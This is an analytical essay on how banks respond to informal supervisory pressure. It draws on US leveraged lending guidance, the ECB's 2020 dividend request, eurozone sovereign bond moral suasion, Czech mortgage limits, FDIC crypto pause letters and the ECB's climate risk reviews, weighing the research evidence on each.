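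Calem, Correa and Lee (2016), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, used bank supervisors' registry of syndicated loans. They treated loans to companies with speculative-grade credit, meaning a relatively high risk of default, as a stand-in for leveraged loans. The March 2013 guidance had no effect on how many of these loans banks made. But in the four quarters after the clarifications, speculative-grade loans' share of banks' new syndicated lending was on average about 27 percentage points below its usual level since the financial crisis. The effect was stronger for foreign banks as a group, although the most active US and foreign banks responded similarly.

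The fall of 27 points is very large, but it is based on comparing banks with their own past, not with lenders the guidance didn't cover, so some of it may have had other causes.

It is not obvious why the clarifications should have mattered so much. According to Liberty Street Economics, they stated that the guidance also applied to:

- subsidiaries of bank holding companies that were not themselves banks;
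- loans that a bank bought from other lenders;
- loans that a bank made in order to sell them.

But the 2013 text had already mentioned subsidiaries, bought loans and loans made for sale. The clarifications may have settled arguments about what the text meant, but a careful reader would have learned little new about its scope.

Banks had probably changed their view of how seriously supervisors took the guidance. The LSTA, the trade association for the US syndicated loan market, wrote that "some publicized punishments" in 2014 persuaded bankers to conform more strictly. *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, by the law firm White & Case, said that examiners could criticise a bank for making a loan that fell short of the standards, and might lower the bank's rating, even if it intended to sell the whole loan. A large fee from one loan might no longer justify that risk.

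Banks may have delayed partly because they needed time to write policies and build systems. But the agencies had set a compliance date of May 21, 2013, nearly eighteen months before the clarifications. The clarifications and the pressure on individual banks came in the same year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The case suggests that guidance can have little effect on profitable business until firms expect consequences, but it does not show whether clearer wording alone would have been enough.

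### Could market conditions explain the fall?

Banks might have cut back even without the supervisors' guidance. Oil prices collapsed in late 2014, which hurt many heavily indebted energy companies, and banks were also adapting to tougher capital rules. Demand for risky loans could have fallen just as supervisors published their clarifications.

Nonbanks increased their leveraged lending while large banks reduced theirs, whereas a general fall in demand should have affected all lenders. Liberty Street Economics also reported that leveraged loans fell as a share of all new corporate term loans, so the decline was not just part of a general slowdown in corporate borrowing. Falling interest rates are also unlikely to have created the appearance of a decline. They would have moved some risky loans below the 2.5-point cutoff and out of the count, but at nonbanks as well as banks.

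Tougher capital rules are harder to dismiss as an explanation because they applied to banks and not to most of their new competitors. The Federal Reserve's 2015 stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a crisis, included trouble in the leveraged loan market for the first time. Calem and colleagues found that the clarifications had an effect separate from any effect of the stress tests.

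Evidence from borrowers also suggests that the guidance had an effect. *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?* (Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri, 2023) compares companies that had previously borrowed from regulated banks with companies that had borrowed from nonbanks. Companies tend to return to a lender they know, so the first group was more exposed to the clarifications. The paper compares companies that borrowed from the same lender at the same time but had different past lenders, and it accounts for lasting differences between borrowers. A company's past lender mattered, which an industry-wide slump would not readily explain.

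These comparisons make it unlikely that market conditions caused the whole fall, but they do not show exactly how much of it supervisors caused. The 27-point estimate is probably at the upper end of the plausible range.

### Where the loans went

Abuzov and colleagues focused on covenants, which are promises in a loan contract that protect the lender. A typical covenant requires the borrower to keep its debt below a set multiple of its earnings. The lender checks this regularly and can step in if the borrower breaks the promise. A covenant-lite loan has no regular financial tests of this kind, which suits the borrower but means the lender may learn of trouble late. The clarifications discouraged banks from offering these loans, while nonbanks could still offer them.

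Companies whose usual banks offered fewer covenant-lite loans were about 37 percent more likely to change lenders after the clarifications. All the extra switching was to lenders that still offered such loans. Banks kept other customers by cutting their interest rates by about half a percentage point relative to those of nonbanks. The weakest borrowers either moved to nonbanks or left the leveraged loan market.

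Banks kept the stronger borrowers on safer terms and lost some of the weaker ones, which looks like a success from the banks' side. But Abuzov and colleagues found no evidence that banks had become less willing to make leveraged loans in general, or to lend to risky companies. In their account, banks lost customers mainly because they could no longer match the terms nonbanks offered. This is a narrower change than the general retreat that both Kim and colleagues and Calem and colleagues describe.

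The studies also differ on how much business moved. Abuzov and colleagues estimate that banks lost only 1.2 percent of the total market to nonbanks, while Calem and colleagues found a 27-point fall. The two figures measure different things, since a bank can greatly reduce the share of risky loans in its own new lending while still arranging most of the risky loans in the market. People can therefore cite the first figure to argue that the guidance did almost nothing, or the second to argue that it transformed the market.

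A study by Schenck and Shi seems to contradict the evidence that borrowers moved to nonbanks. According to Abuzov and colleagues, it found that nonbanks took a larger part in loan syndicates after the 2013 guidance, but that this trend completely reversed after the clarifications. A difference in data may partly explain the conflict. Schenck and Shi used the supervisors' registry, which covers loans arranged by the 18 largest regulated banks. The registry records which investors took part in those loans, but not how many borrowers had a nonbank arrange their loan instead. Abuzov and colleagues had data on loans arranged by both banks and nonbanks, which is better suited to measuring migration.

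### Less risk at banks, but perhaps not in the financial system

Supervisors wanted to make banks safer, but they also wanted to prevent poor-quality loans from increasing risk in the "broader financial system", according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. Moving a bad loan from a bank to an investment fund does little for that second aim unless the fund is better able to bear the loss.

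Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. They called this a "revolving door of risk", because risk that leaves banks when a company borrows from a nonbank instead can return when banks lend to that nonbank. They concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending, but it was less clear whether the financial system had become more stable as a result.

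Even so, the risk that returns to banks may be smaller. If a bank lends $100 million directly to a company and recovers only $70 million, it loses $30 million. If a fund had made the same loan with $60 million from the bank and $40 million from its own investors, the investors would have absorbed the whole loss. The bank would lose money only if losses exceeded $40 million, or if the fund had trouble repaying for some other reason. Moving risky loans from banks to funds can therefore protect depositors even if the company is just as likely to default.

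That benefit depends on how much the fund borrows and how carefully it lends. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but Biswas, Ozkan and Yin (2025) argue that nonbanks monitor borrowers less closely, leaving managers freer to take risks. Their paper, *Non-bank lending and firm performance*, uses data on US syndicated loans from 1997 to 2016, weighted so that the borrowers of banks and nonbanks had similar observable characteristics. In the three years after taking out a loan, companies that borrowed from nonbanks had annual earnings about 1.1 percent lower than those that borrowed from banks. Their earnings and share prices were also more volatile, and they spent more on acquisitions.

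Weaker companies may be more likely to choose nonbanks, so the researchers also used the November 2014 clarifications as a test. They expected banks to respond more in states with strict bank supervisors. They identified those states using the leniency measure from Agarwal and colleagues' study of state and federal examiners. After the clarifications, banks reduced leveraged lending more in those states, while nonbanks did not. Borrowers there became less profitable and took more risk.

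However, the measure of leniency is based on how state-chartered banks are examined, and some of the largest leveraged lenders are national banks, which state examiners do not oversee. The comparison may therefore pick up other differences between states. Even if the comparison is sound, companies may have suffered because they lost access to credit rather than because their new lenders were careless. The study gives reason to worry that guidance on banks alone can make borrowers riskier, but it does not measure the total risk to the financial system.

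Total leveraged lending did not shrink for long. Biswas and colleagues put the US market at $400 billion in 2006 and more than $1 trillion by 2018. The guidance may have slowed this growth but did not prevent it.

### The earlier guidance on property loans

The leveraged lending case is not the only one of its kind. In 2006, the same three agencies issued guidance on commercial property loans, which pay for buildings such as offices, shops and new housing developments. Many small and medium-sized banks had lent heavily in this market. The guidance set out two levels at which a bank could expect closer supervisory attention:

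- construction and land loans of at least 100 percent of the bank's capital;
- total commercial property loans of at least 300 percent of its capital, if they had also grown by 50 percent or more in three years.

Like the 2013 debt marker, these were not legal limits. A bank with $50 million in capital and $60 million in construction loans had not broken any rule, but it could expect an examiner to ask how it was managing the risk.

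William Bassett and Blake Marsh, two Federal Reserve economists, studied the guidance's effects in *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*. After the guidance, commercial property lending at banks above the thresholds grew more slowly than their financial condition and the economy could explain. Their other business lending also slowed, while their lending to households grew faster. This suggests that the banks changed their lending and not just their policies, and that guidance on one kind of loan can affect others.

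Market conditions make it harder to isolate the guidance's effect here than in the leveraged lending case. Property markets fell soon after the guidance came out, and banks with the most property loans were bound to suffer most. Bassett and Marsh allowed for differences between banks and for economic conditions, but it is hard to do so fully because the banks above the threshold were also the most exposed to a crash.

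Both cases show that banks can treat a number in guidance much like a limit when the supervisor has other powers. They also show that guidance can change lending without protecting banks from losses. The property guidance came late in a boom, when banks already held many of the loans, so a bank could slow its growth in these loans and still hold a dangerous amount. Losses on construction and property loans contributed to many bank failures after 2008.

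The two cases differ in whether supervisors had to press banks individually before the banks responded. The property guidance set out in advance which banks would get more attention, whereas the leveraged lending guidance had little effect until supervisors clarified it and banks saw others punished. The clear threshold in the property guidance may have made the prospect of scrutiny more credible from the start, but two cases are too few to be confident of this.

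### Was the guidance really a rule?

The guidance changed banks' behaviour, and that created a legal problem. If banks felt they had to obey it, critics could argue that supervisors had made a rule without going through the proper process. In early 2017, Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the guidance fell under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. Later that year the GAO concluded that the guidance, which the agencies had never sent to Congress, was a rule under the Act.

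The Act's definition of "rule" is broad and can include general statements of policy, so the finding did not mean that the debt marker was legally binding on banks. But it weakened the agencies' position, and their leaders began to play down the guidance. Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, said in early 2018 that "Guidance is guidance", according to the LSTA. Later that year, the agencies issued their statement that they would not enforce guidance as if it were law.

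Sources disagree about whether the pressure on banks then eased, which makes it harder to treat any later return to the market as further evidence that banks had been responding to it. Abuzov and colleagues describe the guidance as having lapsed after the 2016 presidential election. But members of the House Financial Services Committee complained in November 2025 that examiners had continued to enforce it even after the GAO's finding and the later rules on the role of guidance, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). The committee members wanted the guidance withdrawn, so they had reason to stress its force. Still, examiners may keep pressing banks in private even after a public statement that guidance is optional.

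The whole market's growth after 2017 does not settle the matter either, because banks and nonbanks could both have contributed to it. Banks may also have been slow to regain some of the business they lost, since companies tend to stay with lenders they know. A borrower that moved to a nonbank in 2015 might have stayed there even after its old bank became willing to lend again. If so, a few years of supervisory pressure could change the market for much longer.

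### The withdrawal and what followed

On December 5, 2025, the OCC and FDIC withdrew both the 2013 guidance and the 2014 clarifications. The agencies called them "overly restrictive" and blamed them for a significant shift in leveraged lending market share from banks to nonbanks. They also said the guidance had covered some loans by mistake, including loans to financially strong companies, and cited the GAO's finding. The research supports their claim that lending moved to nonbanks, but it is less clear that the guidance caused most of the long-term growth in nonbank lending.

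The two agencies replaced the guidance with eight general principles. A bank should still decide how much risk it will accept, check whether a borrower can reduce its debt over a reasonable period, and monitor loans until they are repaid. But it can choose its own definition of a leveraged loan, and the principles contain no debt-to-earnings marker. The agencies promised to seek public comment before issuing any further guidance on the subject.

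The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), a bulletin issued the same day, states that examiners will continue to review how banks make these loans, rate their risk and set money aside for losses. A bank could therefore still face criticism for a loan at seven times EBITDA, but the examiner would have to explain why that particular loan was unsound.

The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal and declined to comment on it a few days later, according to the news site Banking Dive. Because the Federal Reserve also supervises the parent companies of the largest national banks, few major lenders would be free of its influence. This would limit what researchers could learn by comparing banks under the OCC with banks under the Federal Reserve.

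It is too early to tell how much leveraged lending will return to banks. Meanwhile, the link that Kim and colleagues warned about has become a larger concern. Many of the nonbank lenders are now private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report that found that bank lending to these funds had grown over the previous decade and that outsiders have only a limited view of this market.

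Officials do not agree that this is an immediate danger. In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, but that more information was needed (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Days later, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was looking into how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued private credit loans, and was asking about their total exposure, risk management and collateral quality. The Federal Reserve can ask the banks these questions because it supervises them, but it has no similar authority over most of the funds that borrow from them.

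## Do banks comply when a supervisor only asks, and is that always good?

Banks often comply when a supervisor only asks, sometimes within days, but complying does not always make them safer. In 2020 the ECB asked large banks to stop paying dividends, and nearly all the banks that were still able to stop did so. A decade earlier, governments in financial trouble appear to have persuaded domestic banks to buy bonds that other investors were avoiding, which left the banks more exposed to a crisis.

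### The dividend request of 2020

Once a bank has paid profits to its shareholders, it cannot use that money to absorb losses. On 27 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the ECB recommended that the euro area's largest banks pay no dividends until at least October. It later extended the request to January 2021, then asked banks to keep payments very low until the end of September 2021. The recommendation had no legal force, but a bank that felt legally obliged to pay had to tell its supervisors why.

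In *Supervisory Policy Stimulus*, Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza (2023) used the ECB's confidential surveys of 99 banks' dividend plans. Of the 75 banks that had planned to pay dividends, 53 paid nothing, 11 paid everything they had planned and one paid more. The other ten presumably paid part of what they had planned.

Sources disagree about whether the banks that paid their dividends in full defied the ECB's request to hold them back. Dautovic, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the benefits of euro area dividend distribution recommendations on lending*, wrote that these banks had in effect ignored the request. But according to ECB Banking Supervision's *Dividends* (2021), they had paid before the request came. The totals support the ECB's version. *A new tool in the box* (Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023) reports that banks had planned to pay €37.2 billion and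 had paid €9.6 billion of it by the end of March. That left €27.6 billion, close to the roughly €28 billion that the ECB says banks kept on their books in 2020.

Banks had good reason to take the request seriously, because the ECB could restrict an individual bank's dividends by a binding decision and set each bank's capital requirements. The request also made it easier for banks to stop paying dividends. Banks tend to pay them in a crisis to show strength, so a bank that stopped on its own might have looked weak. When they all stopped together, investors could infer much less about any one of them. Some banks still objected that a blanket request ignored the differences between them.

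Dautović and colleagues found that banks that withheld dividends increased their lending to companies by about 2.2 percentage points more than banks whose dividend plans did not change. They compared how different banks lent to the same company in the same quarter, as the study of Portuguese inspections did, and adjusted for government loan guarantees, payment holidays and cheap central bank funding.

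The 4.4-point effect in the official summary of *Supervisory policy stimulus* (2023) is for a bank that withholds dividends worth 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk). Banks that complied withheld about 0.47 percent on average, which implies an average effect of roughly 2.1 points (4.4 × 0.47).

The extra lending went mostly to companies in sectors that the pandemic had hit hard, and to loans that governments had guaranteed. Banks did not use the money to prop up their worst borrowers. But the effect had disappeared by the last quarter of 2020. The 2021 study found that complying banks also set aside about 5.5 percent more for losses, but their capital ratios barely changed because their lending had grown too.

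The main weakness of both studies is that the comparison group includes banks that had never planned to pay a dividend and may have been weaker from the start. The two groups' lending had followed similar trends before the request, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Most of the researchers also worked for the ECB.

Complying cost banks less than the totals suggest. *System-wide dividend restrictions* (2023) concluded that the request mostly delayed dividends instead of cancelling them. As of September 2020, banks still planned to pay out all but €11.8 billion of the withheld money in 2021. Shareholders did lose money, because the request lowered bank share prices by around 7 percent in two weeks, according to Andreeva, Bochmann and Schneider in *Evaluating the impact of dividend restrictions on euro area bank market values*.

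### How to detect pressure that leaves no record

From 2010 to 2012, investors doubted whether Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain could repay their debts. Banks based in those countries kept buying their own government's bonds, while foreign-owned banks operating there cut back. Many people suspected that governments had pressed domestic banks to buy, but such pressure is hard to prove because a minister can apply it in an unrecorded phone call.

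*The invisible hand of the government* (Ongena, Popov and Van Horen, 2019) uses the timing of government debt repayments to look for pressure on banks to buy government bonds. A government usually repays old bonds by selling new ones, and the amount due varies greatly from month to month because of choices that earlier governments made. Italy had €62.7 billion of debt falling due in September 2011 and €15.7 billion in October. A government has the most reason to press banks in the months when it needs the most buyers.

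The researchers used monthly data on 46 domestic and 14 foreign-owned banks in the five countries from January 2009 to September 2012. They called a month "high-need" if the debt falling due was above the country's median. They then tested whether domestic banks bought more than foreign-owned ones in those months, and whether this gap was wider during the crisis than before it.

In high-need months, the gap between domestic and foreign-owned banks' purchases of government bonds was wider by 7.1 percentage points, measured as a share of the bonds a bank already held. A domestic bank with €1 billion of its government's bonds would have bought about €71 million more in such a month than foreign-owned banks' behaviour would predict.

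Gambling may explain some of the banks' purchases, but a gambling bank has no obvious reason to buy more in exactly the months when old government debt falls due. Risky bonds pay high interest, and a bank that expects to fail along with its government has little to lose by buying them. Ongena and colleagues found signs of such gambling, as domestic banks bought more throughout the crisis. But in the months when old debt fell due, domestic banks did not also buy more foreign government bonds or private securities. There was no similar pattern in Germany, which had no trouble finding buyers for its bonds. The pattern ended after the ECB announced in September 2012 how it would support government bond markets.

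State-owned banks and banks with politicians on their boards were no more likely to buy. The effect came from banks that had received government support in the past, and from small banks that might need it in future because they had little capital or few liquid assets. This fits the theory that banks grant requests in exchange for favours.

The study cannot show that anyone made a request. A domestic bank might have bought bonds unprompted, because a failed bond sale would raise its own borrowing costs or because its bankers felt a patriotic duty. Ongena and colleagues count both motives as moral suasion, so their use of the term covers more than official requests. The comparison also relies on only 14 foreign-owned banks.

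The researchers estimate that moral suasion added €116.6 billion to the domestic banks' bond holdings and raised the median bank's holdings from 3.8 to 6.3 percent of its assets. This rough estimate applies the average monthly effect across the whole crisis. The increase was dangerous. If a bank has capital worth 6 percent of its assets and its government's bonds lose 30 percent of their value, the bank loses about a fifth of its capital with the smaller holding and nearly a third with the larger one. The loss would come just when its government is least able to rescue it. Capital rules treated these bonds as free of risk, so the bank's official capital ratio would have reflected little of this risk beforehand.

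The purchases benefited the public by steadying bond markets while other investors were leaving, but the banks took on more risk by making them. Complying with the dividend request meant keeping a cushion against losses, whereas here the banks complied with a borrower that needed their money.

### Czech mortgage limits, before and after the law

The Czech National Bank (CNB) recommended limits on mortgages for years before it could impose them, which offers a rare chance to compare a request with a rule. It used three ratios:

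- loan-to-value (LTV), the loan as a share of the property's price;
- debt-to-income (DTI), the borrower's total debt as a multiple of annual income;
- debt-service-to-income (DSTI), the share of income that goes on repayments.

The CNB recommended LTV limits from 2015 and added the two income limits in 2018. Parliament gave it the power to set binding limits in 2021, and lenders had to apply them from April 2022, as the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) recorded in 2022.

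Lenders widely followed the Czech National Bank's (CNB) recommendations while they were still optional, according to Czech Leaders' *Czech parliament grants stronger powers to central bank in mortgage, asset markets*. Borrowers' behaviour is stronger evidence that banks complied. In 2018 many borrowers rushed to take out loans before the income limits took effect, which would have made little sense if they had expected banks to ignore the CNB. Hodula, Pfeifer and Ngo found in *Easing of Borrower-Based Measures* that when the CNB loosened its loan-to-value limit and dropped the income limits in the first half of 2020, affected households borrowed more and bought more expensive homes. The recommended limits must therefore have been holding some of them back.

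The effect on lending is harder to measure. New bank loans to households fell 12.9 percent in the first nine months of 2019 from a year earlier, but the CNB's *Risks to financial stability and their indicators* (2019) attributes this partly to less affordable housing and to the earlier rush, which had inflated the 2018 figure. *Cooling the mortgage loan market*, a study of about 82,000 mortgages from 2016 to 2019, found that the LTV limits reduced loan sizes only slightly.

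The limits have since become law, and the CNB (2026) reported in June 2026 that lenders were keeping to the binding LTV limit, which is 80 percent for most borrowers and 90 percent for people under 36 buying a home to live in. The binding income limits were no longer active by then. Compliance seems to have been high both before and after the law, but the evidence for the earlier period is less direct. Lending volumes cannot show whether the law changed compliance, because interest rates were rising rapidly when the binding limits took effect, as Hodula, Malovaná and Pfeifer (2026) point out in *When Monetary and Macroprudential Policies Tighten Together*.

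The law probably helped most by protecting careful lenders from competition. When the CNB announced the binding limits, its head of financial stability, Jan Frait, said only some banks were making loans with very high debt relative to income. He feared that cautious banks would loosen their standards to avoid losing customers.

Czech banks could expect stricter measures if they ignored even the early recommendations. In September 2016, the finance ministry was already drafting a law to make the limits binding, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech National Bank to be handed extended powers over mortgage market* (2016). The CNB's 2019 report also listed extra capital requirements for property lending as a tool it had not yet used.

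The CNB still makes requests even though it now has the power to impose limits. From April 2026 it recommended an LTV limit of 70 percent and a DTI limit of 7 for investment mortgages, which finance homes that the buyer does not intend to live in. Suppose a buyer earns 500,000 koruna a year, has no other debts and wants to buy a flat for 6 million. The LTV limit would allow a loan of 4.2 million koruna, but the DTI limit would reduce it to 3.5 million.

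Borrowers again rushed to get loans before the recommendation took effect. In June the CNB saw no systematic attempts to get around its limits or recommendations, but most of its board wanted a detailed assessment later. Frait, by then a board member, and his colleague Jakub Seidler added that binding income limits could become unavoidable if lending standards kept slipping. Lenders could read this warning in the published minutes.

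### Central bank credit behind the request in Japan

From the 1950s until 1991, the Bank of Japan used "window guidance" to tell large commercial banks how much they could increase their lending each quarter. No law required the banks to obey, but for much of the period they depended on central bank credit, often at below-market rates, and the Bank of Japan could reduce that credit if a bank lent too much.

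Banks generally stayed within their lending ceilings, but economists disagree about how much the ceilings restrained total lending. Akiyoshi Horiuchi argued that lenders outside the system made up the difference, which would be an early case of risk migration. Richard Werner argues that generous ceilings in the late 1980s pushed banks to lend more and fed Japan's property bubble. His account is controversial, but if he is right, banks made a policy mistake worse by complying.

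### Pressure that courts and the public rarely see

A bank can challenge a formal order in court, but it has much less to challenge when a supervisor makes a private request. Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC sent confidential letters to more than twenty banks that were offering or planning crypto-asset services. It asked them to pause these activities, or not to expand them, while it reviewed the risks. In October 2023, the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had set no timetable for reviewing the banks' answers, so a temporary pause could last indefinitely.

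The banks could not complain in public, because US law restricts what they may disclose about their supervision. The letters became public only after the crypto exchange Coinbase backed a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. In February 2025 the FDIC released many more documents. Travis Hill, then its acting chairman and a critic of the earlier policy, said that most of the banks had stopped trying.

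The FDIC had grounds for concern. Silvergate and Signature, two banks with many crypto customers, collapsed in March 2023. But the FDIC could send the letters without proving that a particular service was unsafe, as it would have had to do for a contested formal order. If some of the paused services were harmless, neither a court nor the public could have determined that.

The Supreme Court set one limit on informal pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA also alleged that she had privately offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

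The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten a company with government action to punish the group's speech. In deciding whether words amount to a threat, courts should consider the speaker's power over the listener, since a company is less free to ignore someone who can penalise it. Words that sound like advice can therefore count as coercion in law when the speaker has that power.

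The ruling offers banks only limited protection. It came before any trial of the facts, and in July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The ruling also concerns speech, so a bank asked to hold back dividends or pause a crypto service would usually have no similar claim.

Supervisors have three main arguments for keeping informal requests. The first is speed. The ECB made its dividend request about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, whereas a new rule can take months or years. The second is confidentiality, because news that a supervisor is worried about a bank can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The third is that a supervisor can fit a private request to one bank's weaknesses, while a general rule may be too strict for some banks and too lax for others.

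These arguments do not justify every kind of secrecy. The ECB acted quickly and publicly, giving its reasons and an end date from the start. The FDIC could have kept each bank's name private while publishing its general policy and a deadline for its reviews. That would have preserved most of the benefits of an informal request and let outsiders judge the policy.

### What the obedient banks had in common

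| Request | Who received it | What the authority could check | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend dividends | About 100 large euro area banks | Dividend payments | ECB powers over dividends and capital |
| Buy government bonds (inferred) | Domestic banks in five countries | Bond purchases | Past and future state support |
| Limit risky mortgages | Czech mortgage lenders | Loan data | Capital requirements and a planned law |
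| Limit loan growth | Large Japanese banks | Total lending | Central bank credit |
| Pause crypto services | More than twenty US banks | Whether the service went ahead | FDIC examinations and enforcement |

In each case the authority dealt with a fairly small group of firms, so it could follow up with any that refused. It could check compliance by looking at a payment, a purchase or a loan, without judging the quality of the bank's internal controls, so a bank could not satisfy the request with a new policy document alone. Every bank also expected to need something from the same authority again, whether a good rating, a loan or a rescue.

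These conditions do not guarantee quick compliance, since they also held for the leveraged lending guidance, which banks were slow to follow. That guidance left banks room to argue about which loans were acceptable, and a bank that turned down a deal could lose the fee to a rival. The dividend request left little to interpret, and a bank that complied with it lost no customers to competitors.

These cases probably also overstate how often banks comply. When a bank refuses a private request and the supervisor drops the matter, neither has much reason to tell anyone, so researchers are more likely to hear about requests that worked.

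## Do surveys, self-assessments and reviews change firms by themselves?

Answering a supervisor's questionnaire may itself change what a firm does, even if the supervisor asks for nothing more. Experiments show that answering questions sometimes changes people's behaviour. For firms, one of the most detailed records comes from the ECB, which has questioned and reviewed large banks about climate risk since 2020. Those banks improved a great deal, but the ECB had the power to penalise them throughout, and most of the deeper changes came after it had set deadlines and threatened to enforce them.

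### Surveys sometimes change what people do

In 2011 Alix Zwane and her co-authors published five field experiments on whether answering a survey changes what people do later. They varied which households to interview, or how often. One experiment looked at water treatment in Kenya, two at health insurance in the Philippines, and two at small loans in Morocco and India. The surveys increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of insurance, but had no effect on borrowing.

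In one of the Philippine experiments, surveyed households were 25 percent more likely to take out insurance, even if the offer came several months after the interview, according to the World Bank blog post *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*. At most six of the survey's hundreds of questions were about insurance. The researchers measured take-up from administrative records, so households were probably not just trying to please an interviewer. Zwane and her co-authors suspect that the questions reminded people of something they had neglected. People may already think about borrowing often enough not to need a reminder.

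Subsistence farmers in Kenya, who are closer to small businesses, reacted similarly. Treurniet (2021), in *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, studied farmers' groups in which researchers had interviewed randomly chosen members. A few weeks later, all the groups could buy a product that reduces a fungal poison in maize. Sales records for 2,572 farmers showed that being surveyed raised the share who bought it by 9.2 percentage points. At most nine of up to 158 questions concerned the poison, and they gave little information about the product beyond its existence. Treurniet could not tell whether the survey had drawn farmers' attention to the problem, hinted that researchers would approve of the purchase, or made farmers feel observed. The sales records also don't show whether buyers applied the product properly.

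Asking people more questions does not always have a larger effect. Stephan, Hetschko and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Observed?*, studied German job seekers who had signed up for a demanding monthly survey on a phone app. The researchers randomly excluded 804 of them and let 1,526 take part. Official records showed no average difference between the groups in employment or other labour market outcomes over the following year.

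Questions can also have unintended effects. In an experiment by Crossley and colleagues, described by Stephan and colleagues, households that answered detailed questions about their retirement needs then saved less, perhaps because they realised they needed less than they had thought.

These results are weak evidence about firms. A farmer worried by a survey question can decide alone to buy the remedy, whereas the person who fills in a bank's questionnaire may have no say over its lending. A large bank also pays people to watch for risks, so a reminder should affect it less. But a household has no obligations to a researcher, while a bank knows that its supervisor will read its answers and may come back with harder questions. A supervisor's questionnaire may therefore have more effect than a researcher's survey, though part of that effect would come from the supervisor's authority rather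 than the questions themselves.

### What the ECB found when it asked about climate risk

In November 2020 the ECB published a guide to how it expected banks to manage climate-related and environmental risks. These include floods that damage mortgaged homes and losses on loans to companies that depend on fossil fuels. The guide asked banks, for example, to calculate the share of carbon-related assets in each portfolio. Its recommendations were non-binding (Euronews, 2023).

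Early in 2021 the ECB asked banks to assess themselves against the guide and submit their plans for improvement. According to the ECB's *Walking the talk* (2022), no bank was close to meeting all the expectations, and few had practices that noticeably affected their strategy or their risks. The ECB gave banks feedback in the third quarter and imposed a first set of binding requirements the same year, so banks faced only questions for a short time.

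In 2022 the ECB carried out a thematic review of 107 large banks, while national authorities reviewed 79 smaller ones. More than 85 percent of the large banks now had at least basic practices in most areas. A bank at the basic level had made a first map of its exposures, given staff responsibility for them, chosen some indicators and written a plan for at least part of the risk. This was a large change in little more than a year, but it was mostly in documents and organisation charts.

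The review found that 55 percent of the banks had drawn up procedures but not implemented them properly. Some had declared relevant borrowers out of scope, and others had left information they already held out of their credit decisions. Fewer than 10 percent used sufficiently detailed and forward-looking information about the risks, and 96 percent had blind spots in important sectors, regions or types of risk. Around a tenth had made no material progress since 2021. No bank's practices covered all its material risks, so the share that fully met the expectations was still zero.

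### Deadlines, threats and penalties

The ECB then sent each large bank a letter that listed about 25 shortcomings on average and set individual deadlines. The ECB (2022) also announced minimum milestones for all of them:

- by March 2023, classify the risks and fully assess how they affect the bank;
- by the end of 2023, include them in governance, strategy and risk management;
- by the end of 2024, meet all the remaining expectations, including those on stress tests and capital planning.

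The ECB said it would take enforcement action if necessary. It had already imposed binding requirements on more than 30 banks in that year's supervisory assessment. For a few banks, the climate findings affected the overall score, which influences how much capital a bank must hold.

Several banks missed the March 2023 deadline. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said that no bank yet fully met the 2020 expectations and that enforcement had begun, Delano reported. The ECB issued binding decisions and threatened periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a bank fails to comply. By October 2024, Elderson was saying that only a "small group of outliers" still lacked the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *ECB warns banks of yet more fines over climate risk management* (2024).

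By the end of 2024, 56 percent of banks had leading practices for at least some of their exposures, up from 3 percent in 2022, according to ESG Today's *ECB Says Banks are Getting Better at Managing Climate, Nature Risks*. All banks included climate risk in their stress tests, up from 41 percent, as XBRL International's *ECB sees climate risk practices improving, but patchy coverage remains* (2025) reported. Both figures describe banks' practices, not just their policies. But Elderson (2025) acknowledged in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* that banks often applied the better methods to only some of the relevant loans, regions and types of risk. The 56 percent is therefore not the share of banks that met the expectations.

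The ECB (2025) imposed the first penalty in November 2025, charging the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650 for failing to assess its climate risks sufficiently before a binding deadline. In February 2026 it charged Crédit Agricole, one of France's largest banks, €7,551,050 for a similar failure. According to the law firm Peters & Peters, the ECB issued its decision on 8 February 2024 and set a deadline of 31 May, which Crédit Agricole missed by 75 days. The penalty was about €100,700 for each day of delay.

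### How much changed before the threat was credible?

Whether the reviews changed banks by themselves depends on when banks began to expect penalties. The ECB first publicly warned all banks of penalties in November 2022, and threatened individual banks after the first deadline passed in March 2023. By then most large banks had gone from very little to basic practices. Most of the change on paper therefore came before penalties were imminent, and most of the measured change in practice came later.

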